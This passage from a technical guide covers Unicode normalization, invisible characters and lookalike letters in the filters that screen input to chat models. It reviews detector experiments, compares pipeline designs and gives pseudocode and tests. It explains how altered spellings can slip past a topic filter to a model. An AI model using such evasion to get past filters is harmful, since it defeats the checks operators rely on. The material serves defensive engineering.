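A classifier also has to cope with unusual text. Its developer can clean the text before the classifier receives it, or train the classifier on unusual examples. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, compared the two approaches in a classifier that judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It extends Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large. The clean-up has five steps:

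1. Replace Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and styled lookalikes with Latin letters, using a hand-picked table.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, dashes, fractions and similar signs with ASCII.
3. Apply NFKD, delete all combining marks and apply NFC.
4. Delete all format characters, including zero-width spaces and soft hyphens.
5. Reduce repeated white space.

The researchers call this clean-up idempotent, but a second run can change the text. The clean-up normalizes before it deletes invisible characters, so a zero-width non-joiner between two Korean letters of one syllable stops them from combining until the second run. The paper's examples also show capital letters becoming lowercase, though none of the five steps changes case. A developer who wants to copy the clean-up should therefore test the published code.

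The training data contain 1,549,358 English texts, half written by people and half by machines. More than a third come from RAID, a public benchmark that includes each text in its original form and with 11 kinds of alteration, such as synonyms, misspellings, lookalike characters and zero-width spaces. For the main test, the researchers submitted results for 672,000 other RAID texts whose correct labels are secret.

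They trained one classifier on cleaned text and one on raw text, and tested each with and without cleaning the incoming text. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts detected when the threshold is set so that 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged:

| Training text | Incoming text | All texts | Unaltered | Lookalikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
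| Cleaned | Raw | 79.5 | 95.3 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier trained on cleaned text was nearly useless against lookalike characters and zero-width spaces unless the incoming text was clean too, because its training data contained neither. Cleaning turns an altered training text back into the original, and the researchers then discard it as a duplicate. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, this left 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%.

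Mady and colleagues recommend training on raw text and cleaning only the incoming text. This is sensible because the classifier still has some protection if the cleaning misses a character. But the evidence that it works better than cleaning both the training text and the incoming text is weak. The difference is 2.05 percentage points, of which 1.54 also appear on unaltered text and so don't reflect resistance to alterations. The cleaned training set was also smaller. Each result comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration with different random starting values varied by 10.68 points. The drop from 95% to 11% and 1% is far too large for such variation to explain.

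Cleaning the input text made little difference on the other RAID categories and none on two outside benchmarks without unusual characters. Paraphrased texts remained the hardest to detect, and the recommended configuration caught 89.6% of them. The same pattern appeared with Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a different tokenizer and no trained classifier. Its score for separating human from machine text (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with lookalike characters.

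Adding a component that measured 30 features of style reduced detection in all four combinations, and in one case the detection rate on poetry fell from 87.9% to 38.1%. Training on paraphrases, which the "ConPara" in the detector's name refers to, did not improve results, so the recommended version omits it. Using about six times as many RAID examples raised the RAID result by 0.55 points but lowered the result on another benchmark, MAGE, by 3.42.

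### From detecting machine-written text to other filters

The cause of these failures probably affects other classifiers too. Lookalike characters made the tokenizers of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa produce between 3.4 and 4.1 times as many tokens. A topic filter that uses one of these tokenizers receives the same fragments, so it is likely to perform somewhat worse as well. According to the literature review by Altıntaş and colleagues, safety classifiers can also fail when the same text is split into different tokens.

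The loss is unlikely to be the same size for the bakery's filter. A detector of machine-written text looks for traces of style across a whole passage, while the filter has to find a single request. The detector can also tolerate a much rougher clean-up. Deleting combining marks turns the Japanese word かぎ (key) into かき (persimmon), because NFKD separates the mark that distinguishes *gi* from *ki*. Such changes would ruin a topic filter for Japanese. Mady and colleagues limit their claims to English.

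After cleaning, texts with lookalikes scored exactly the same as unaltered ones, which suggests that the hand-picked table covered all the lookalikes in the test. This perfect recovery may not extend to real users, because a person looking for a gap can choose a character that the table lacks.

The experiment's most important limitation is that no language model acts on the text after the classifier labels it. The experiment measures only whether the label is correct, so it can't show how often a filter and a model interpret the same message differently, which is what matters for a filter in front of a chat application.

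### Defences that don't rely on a complete table

A developer can train a classifier to read raw text, hoping it will learn unusual spellings as the language model does. This works to some extent, as the detector trained on raw text caught 85.8% of machine-written texts containing lookalikes without any clean-up. But it was trained on examples of the same alterations, and it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers are also usually much smaller than the models they protect. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, stronger models generally tolerated unusual input better, so a large model may understand a spelling that a small classifier misses.

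Filtering with the same large model narrows this gap but takes more compute per message. Some gap remains because the filter gives the model a different prompt. In the maths test, adding one instruction raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the same kind of altered text by 15 percentage points.

Rejecting rare characters takes fewer resources and is easier to review. If the bakery accepts only the letters, digits and punctuation that its customers normally use, most lookalikes and invisible characters never reach the model. However, which characters are rare depends on the customers. A rule that suits an English-speaking neighbourhood will reject a Polish surname, and the customer will seldom know why. The rule also lets *wafle* through, because all its letters are common.

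Finally, a developer can limit what the model can do, on the assumption that the filter will sometimes fail. If the bakery's assistant can only select items from an order form, and the form no longer lists waffles, a customer can't order them by using an unusual spelling. This limit takes effect after the model has interpreted the message, so the developer doesn't have to predict spellings.

Such a limit protects against actions but doesn't stop the model from answering on a forbidden subject. An output filter can help, because chat models normally answer in ordinary spelling even when the question was garbled, but a customer can also ask for an answer in unusual spelling. Strict limits also make the assistant less useful, since one that can't change an order after sending it to the kitchen can't correct a customer's honest mistake.

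## Designing and testing a consistent order

A developer can make sure that the filter and the language model receive text in a known form, even though nobody can predict every spelling the model will be able to interpret. The Unicode Consortium's annex on normalization describes two strategies for building a system that respects canonical equivalence, meaning that canonically equivalent inputs always lead to canonically equivalent outputs.

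One strategy requires every component to treat canonically equivalent strings the same way. A chat application can't follow it, because *café* can be written with é as a single code point or as e plus a combining accent. A string-matching filter finds one spelling and misses the other, and a model without a normalizer receives different tokens for them.

The other strategy is to choose a normalization form and have every component preserve it, so that normalized input always gives normalized output. The system must then reject or convert text in any other form, either where the text enters the system or in front of each component. The annex also describes a variant in which components mark the text they produce as normalized. The receiving component converts unmarked text and rejects text with a wrong mark.

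The annex applies this only to NFC and NFD. A filter often needs NFKC as well, which removes more distinctions between characters, so a developer also has to decide which version of the text to give the model.

### Four designs

| Design | Guarantee | Cost | Failure left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject text that isn't in the chosen form | The filter and the model both get exactly what the user sent | Harmless messages fail | A later stage applies a stronger form |
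| Normalize once at entry and pass on only the result | The filter and the model get the same string | The model loses what the form erases | Text enters by another route |
| Normalize a copy for the filter and give the model the original | The model gets the user's own notation | Developers must keep two versions apart | Normalization makes a forbidden text look permitted |
| Check both the original and the normalized text | The check is valid whether or not the model's tokenizer applies the same form | More computing and more needless rejections | A later stage rewrites the text in a third way |

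Rejection is the easiest design to review. It is also fast because, according to the annex, checking whether a text is normalized takes much less time than converting it, especially for NFC. In Python, `unicodedata.is_normalized("NFC", s)` does this check. Most text passes, but some ordinary, correctly spelled text doesn't. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, found two encodings of the Hindi word for "flood" in one professionally edited collection. One uses U+095D, which NFC always splits into two code points, so this design would reject it even though it looks the same as the accepted encoding. With NFKC, the design is unsuitable for chat because it rejects every message that contains a no-break space or the single-character ellipsis (…) that word processors insert.

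Normalizing at entry avoids these rejections, but it misses text that reaches the template without passing through the entry function, such as a tool result. A programmer can guard against this by giving cleaned text its own data type, say `CleanText`, which only the cleaning function can create. If the filter and the template accept only this type, the compiler or type checker reports any route that skips cleaning. The type serves the same purpose as the annex's marks.

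Filtering a normalized copy of the text preserves the exponent in 2⁵ for the model. However, this design fails when a filter rule depends on a distinction that normalization erases, as in the children's calculator example.

Checking both versions covers that case too. If one check needlessly rejects 0.2% of messages and the other 0.3%, together they needlessly reject between 0.3% and 0.5%, depending on their overlap. The second check is necessary only when the two versions differ, which saves most of the extra computing. But this design still misses *waffle* with a soft hyphen in it if a later stage deletes soft hyphens.

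### What cleaning costs legitimate users

Consistent normalization can help users as well as filters. Gorman and Pinter trained a program to identify the grammatical links between words, first on unmodified Hindi text and then on the same text in NFKC. Normalizing took almost no effort and slightly raised the share of words the program linked and labelled correctly, from 87.09% to 87.38%. NFKC separates a Hindi letter and its dot into two characters, though they write that it joins them into one. This error doesn't affect the result, because the gain comes from treating all the text alike.

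Any of the four normalization forms will do for accents, but the choice matters for mathematics. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that adding NFKC to the tokenizer of a large multilingual model lowered the average number of tokens per word by at most 0.8% in any language and made 2² and 22 identical, so the developers left normalization out. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives the same reason for choosing NFC.

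Rewriting formulas in LaTeX protects them from all four Unicode normalization forms, because LaTeX is made of ASCII characters. But it can make models less accurate, at least small ones. The 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained lost 22% of their accuracy on average when simple questions contained LaTeX.

Source code is even more sensitive, because a coding assistant may have to return a file exactly as it was. As *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) notes, a tokenizer that normalizes can't guarantee this. Suppose a programmer has written this test for a function that expands ligatures:

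```python
assert expand("ﬁ") == "fi"
```

NFKC turns the ligature in the first pair of quotation marks into plain letters. The test then passes even if `expand` does nothing.

NFC can also hide a fault in a user's code. The Greek question mark (U+037E) looks like a semicolon but causes an error in most programming languages. The two characters are canonically equivalent, and every normalization form replaces the Greek question mark with a semicolon. If a user asks why the line fails, the model receives a semicolon and replies that the line looks correct.

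Removing invisible characters mostly affects people who write in certain scripts. The Unicode Consortium's UTS #39 gives the three word examples in this table, and AWS describes the flag:

| Text | Invisible characters | Result of deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Persian word for "a letter" | Zero-width non-joiner | The word means "names of" |
| Malayalam word for "eyewitness" | Zero-width non-joiner | The spelling is wrong |
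| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | Zero-width joiner | "Sri" has an unacceptable shape |
| Flag of England | Six tag characters | Plain black flag |

The Sinhala name stays legible without the space between its two words, so here the invisible character matters more than the visible gap.

Some models can't use the joiners anyway. Gorman and Pinter cite research that found that the vocabulary of Google's mT5 lacks both, probably because cleaning code had deleted them from the training text. Their absence hurts Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala.

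A filter can keep some joiners and delete others. UTS #39 describes contexts in which identifiers may contain them. Roughly, a non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect in a cursive script. In Indian and related scripts, either joiner may follow a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's vowel, if the joiner affects how consonants combine. The non-joiner in the Persian word meets the first condition, because the letters on either side would otherwise connect. A non-joiner between the two f's of *waffle* meets neither condition, so the cleaning code can delete it.

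These rules cover identifiers, so a chat application needs an exception for emoji, many of which use the zero-width joiner. The astronaut emoji, for example, is a person emoji joined to a rocket emoji. Tag characters need a narrower exception that keeps them only in the exact sequences for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

The context rules still leave some invisible differences. According to UTS #39, Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with and without the joiner. The copy that the filter compares with its blocklist should therefore contain no joiners.

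Deleting accents also merges words, such as the Greek νόμος (law) and νομός (county).

Lookalike tables do the most damage when a program uses them to rewrite text. The documentation of translit, a software library for cleaning and transliterating text, shows its filter setting turning Москва (Moscow) into *mocĸвa*, a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. A larger table can do more damage. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of machine-written text. Unicode's full table replaced 98.0% of the inserted lookalikes, and a hand-picked table of 47 pairs replaced 61.8%. But the full table caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more unaltered human texts, while the short table caused no such increase. Removing zero-width characters was much safer and restored 97% of the altered documents exactly.

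Using the table only to compare words avoids garbled text but can still cause false alarms. Suppose a grocer has run out of oca, a root vegetable, and blocks the word. The Russian word оса (wasp) has the same skeleton, so the filter rejects a customer's question about wasps. The grocer could limit the comparison to words that mix scripts. This would let оса through, but it would also let through any blocked word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

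### Which design for which use

A chat application should normalize input to NFC at entry and pass the result to every later stage. For the filter, it should also compute a comparison key from that text using stronger normalization. This keeps exponents and fractions intact for the model and lets the filter match full-width letters and ligatures to their ordinary equivalents. If the tokenizer applies NFKC, the filter should also check the NFKC version.

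For source code, the model should get the original text, and the filter should check both the original and the normalized version. Even NFC changes too much here, since it turns the Greek question mark into a semicolon, but some tokenizers, including Qwen's, apply it anyway. The application can avoid this change by writing unusual characters as escapes, such as `\u037E`, before the filter runs. Some languages also have their own normalization rules. Python converts variable names to NFKC but leaves text in quotation marks alone, so *ﬁle* and *file* are the same variable but different strings. Normalizing the whole program can't reproduce this because it changes the strings too.

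Rejecting text works best for identifiers, such as user names, because a person who can't register one name can choose another, and no sentence loses its meaning. UTS #39 supports this design. Its general profile excludes characters that can't occur in NFKC text, and its email profile requires the part before the @ to be in NFKC. Since Unicode 15.0, the general profile has also excluded both joiners. A service with many Persian or Sinhala users may want to permit them in the contexts described above, but it must document this change if it claims to follow the profile.

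Document retrieval needs two versions of each passage. The search index holds a strongly normalized key, so that a question about a *fine* also finds a PDF in which the word contains the "fi" ligature. A separate store holds the NFC text, which the model receives. The application has to normalize questions in the same way as index keys.

Some retrieval software deletes all non-ASCII characters. In translit's example, this reduces a two-word Russian greeting to a single space, so a search can no longer find the document. Translit's retrieval setting instead writes the greeting in Latin letters (*Privet mir*). Its documentation advises against sending such text to a model, on the grounds that models handle the original script better and modern tokenizers normalize text anyway. The claim about tokenizers is too general, since neither Llama's standard tokenizer nor gpt-oss's has a normalizer.

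The application needs to check a passage again when it retrieves it, even if the passage passed the filter when it entered the index. The blocklist may have changed since then, and the template will place the passage next to other text.

### A reference order

The following pseudocode is for a chat application that also reads documents and tool results:

```text
for each part (user message, document, tool result):
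    raw  = decode(part)              # 1 strict, one decoder for all stages
    check_raw(raw)                   # 2 length, odd mixtures, log entry
    text = remove_or_reject(raw)     # 3 invisible characters
    text = NFC(text)                 # 4
    key  = skeleton(fold(text))      # 5 a copy, for comparison only
    if filter(text, key) == reject:  # 6
        leave out this part, or stop if it is the user message

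prompt = join(template, texts)       # 7 a line break at every boundary
seen   = tokenizer_normalizer(prompt)
if final_check(seen) == reject:      # 8
    stop

tokens = encode(prompt)              # 9 no reserved tokens from these parts
```

If a part carries a digital signature, the application verifies it on the bytes before step 1.

Decoding comes first because all the other rules apply to characters. If the application expands escapes, such as those in JSON or HTML, it should do so at this stage, and no later stage should decode again. The decoder may stop at malformed bytes or replace them with U+FFFD.

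The raw checks, including the first of the two length limits, come before removal because removal destroys the evidence they need.

Removal comes before normalization because deleting a character can put an accent next to its letter, as with the non-joiner in *café*. The clean-up in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a test of defences against messages hidden in a model's answers, applies NFC first and then deletes all format characters, so the result may not be in NFC.

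Step 3 should also follow a fixed order. It should first delete characters that are never wanted, such as soft hyphens, and then check the characters around each joiner or non-joiner. Otherwise, a soft hyphen next to the non-joiner in the Persian word would separate it from the letter that justifies keeping it, and the code would delete the non-joiner along with the soft hyphen. If a message contains characters that have no legitimate use there, such as noncharacters, rejecting it is simpler than deleting them and doesn't bring together characters that were apart.

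The pipeline computes the comparison key after NFC and never sends it to the model. In the pseudocode, `fold` is NFKC_Casefold, which deletes the remaining joiners, and `skeleton` applies the lookalike table. Blocklist entries must go through the same two functions.

The filter runs on each part before the parts are joined, so the application can leave out a bad document and answer from the others. This check can't catch blocked words that form across the boundary between two parts, so the final check examines the assembled prompt. It applies the tokenizer's own normalizer first so that it examines the same text the tokenizer will divide. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends more generally that an application treat transformed text as untrusted until it has been classified again, and record where each segment came from. The final check needs those records because it has to ignore blocked words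 in the developer's own instructions.

A developer using a hosted model may not know which normalizer the tokenizer uses, so the final check should examine both the NFC and NFKC versions of the prompt.

Tokenization comes last, and nothing may change the prompt between steps 8 and 9. The application encodes each part separately. The line breaks ensure that normalizing the parts one at a time gives the same text as normalizing the whole prompt.

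### One message in nine steps

A customer asks the bakery for "1¼ kg of crème caramel, please". The text comes from a web page that stores the è as two code points and has a soft hyphen inside *caramel*. The bakery still blocks *waffle*.

| Step | Result | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode | 35 valid bytes become text | 32 |
| 2. Check raw text | Short enough; the log records the original | 32 |
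| 3. Remove | The soft hyphen disappears | 31 |
| 4. NFC | 1¼ kg of crème caramel, please | 30 |
| 5. Comparison key | The folded copy begins with 11⁄4 kg | 32 before the skeleton |
| 6. Filter | No match for *waffle*; accepted | 30 |
| 7. Join | Instructions, line break, message | Depends on the template |
| 8. Final check | Nothing new at the boundary; accepted | Unchanged |
| 9. Tokenize | The model receives the order for 1¼ kg | |

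The copy in step 5 contains the wrong quantity, and the skeleton then turns each 1 into l and each m into rn. None of this matters as long as only the filter uses the copy.

If the model's tokenizer applies NFKC, the model receives the wrong quantity too. The final check won't stop the message, because 11⁄4 isn't forbidden text. To prevent the error, the bakery would have to rewrite mixed fractions before step 4, for example as "1 1/4". A consistent order ensures that the right text gets checked, but it doesn't prevent normalization from changing the quantity.

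### Testing the whole clean-up

NFC is idempotent, but a clean-up that contains it may not be, so the test has to cover all the steps together. If P is the whole clean-up, then P(P(*s*)) = P(*s*) should hold for every test string. The order in *STEGOGUARD-LM* fails this test when a zero-width non-joiner sits between an e and a combining acute accent. The first run removes the non-joiner but leaves the e and the accent as two code points, and the second run combines them into é.

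Another test generates different spellings of the same text and checks that the pipeline treats them alike. The following code randomly converts each character to NFC or NFD. The result is always canonically equivalent to the original, because replacing part of a string with a canonically equivalent part keeps the whole string equivalent.

```python
import random, unicodedata

def respell(s):
    return "".join(
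        unicodedata.normalize(random.choice(["NFC", "NFD"]), c)
        for c in s)

def test(clean, accepts, samples):
    for s in samples:                        # samples in NFC
        expected = clean(s)
        assert clean(expected) == expected   # idempotent
        for _ in range(100):
            t = respell(s)
            assert clean(t) == expected      # same text
            assert accepts(t) == accepts(s)  # same verdict
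```

Here `clean` stands for steps 3 and 4, and `accepts` for the whole pipeline's accept-or-reject result. The phrase *crème brûlée* has three accented letters, so it has 2³ = 8 spellings, and 100 attempts will almost certainly cover them all. Short samples are better because a page with 30 accented letters has more than a billion spellings.

`respell` doesn't produce every equivalent spelling. The Vietnamese letter ế can also be written as ê followed by an acute accent, but `respell` decomposes it completely or not at all. It also never reorders accents. A fuller generator would do both, and would replace characters with their compatibility variants to test the comparison key. For those variants, the test should require the same verdict but not the same cleaned text, since NFC keeps them distinct by design. Rules that depend on such a distinction, like the calculator's, need their own expected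 results.

### Testing agreement between stages

A stage can pass its own tests and still receive the wrong string. To detect this, the filter and the code that builds the prompt can each log a hash (a short value that in practice differs whenever the text differs) of every part they receive. If the two hashes for an accepted message don't match, something rewrote the message between the two stages. The final check and the tokenizer can do the same for the assembled prompt. These comparisons also work in normal operation, so they can detect rewriting steps added later. Short messages are easy to guess from their hashes, so the hashes need the same protection as the messages.

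The tokenizer parity test covers whatever happens after that point, as far as the tokenizer is accessible.

The operator should also fix, or "pin", the Unicode version of every stage and the version of any lookalike tables. Python reports its Unicode version as `unicodedata.unidata_version`, and an automatic test can compare this with the expected value so that an operating system or Python update doesn't change the filter unnoticed. When the operator updates the Unicode version, the normalizer in front of the filter must change before the other stages or at the same time. After each update, the operator should rerun the Consortium's conformance file and test a string containing a recently added character that has a mapping, such as the outlined digit six.

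### Measuring false alarms by language

A filter can work badly for a small group even when its average error rate is low. Suppose a service receives 20,000 harmless messages in English and 200 in Persian, and the filter rejects 20 in each language. The overall false rejection rate is about 0.2%, but the rate for Persian is 10%.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports such errors from an input scanner for AI systems that make payments. In a test on 50 invented harmless samples, the false alarms clustered in three kinds of text, with two each in Hebrew shop policies, code blocks that mention payments, and tutorials with numbered steps. This is useful for finding faulty rules, but 50 samples are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate for Hebrew. Even if a filter rejects none of 300 harmless messages in a language, the true rate could still be about 1%, at the 95%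 confidence level.

A test collection should contain at least several hundred messages for each important language, with separate groups for code, mathematics and emoji. The messages should come from real traffic if users' privacy allows it, because invented ones seldom contain the stray soft hyphens and old encodings found in copied text. The developer should count how many harmless messages the clean-up changes and ask people who read the language to check a sample. A rejected message produces an error that someone may report, but if the clean-up changes a word meaning "a letter" into one meaning "names of", the filter accepts the message and the model answers the wrong question.

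The same collection can help decide whether to clean every message or only suspicious ones. *STEGOGUARD-LM* compares the two by applying each clean-up to altered and harmless texts, once to all of them and once to only those a detector has flagged. Cleaning only flagged messages spares most harmless text, but every message the detector misses reaches the model uncleaned. Cleaning everything is the better choice for NFC and the context rules for joiners, which change little. A harsher step, such as deleting all format characters, is easier to justify if it is applied only to flagged messages and the filter then checks the result.
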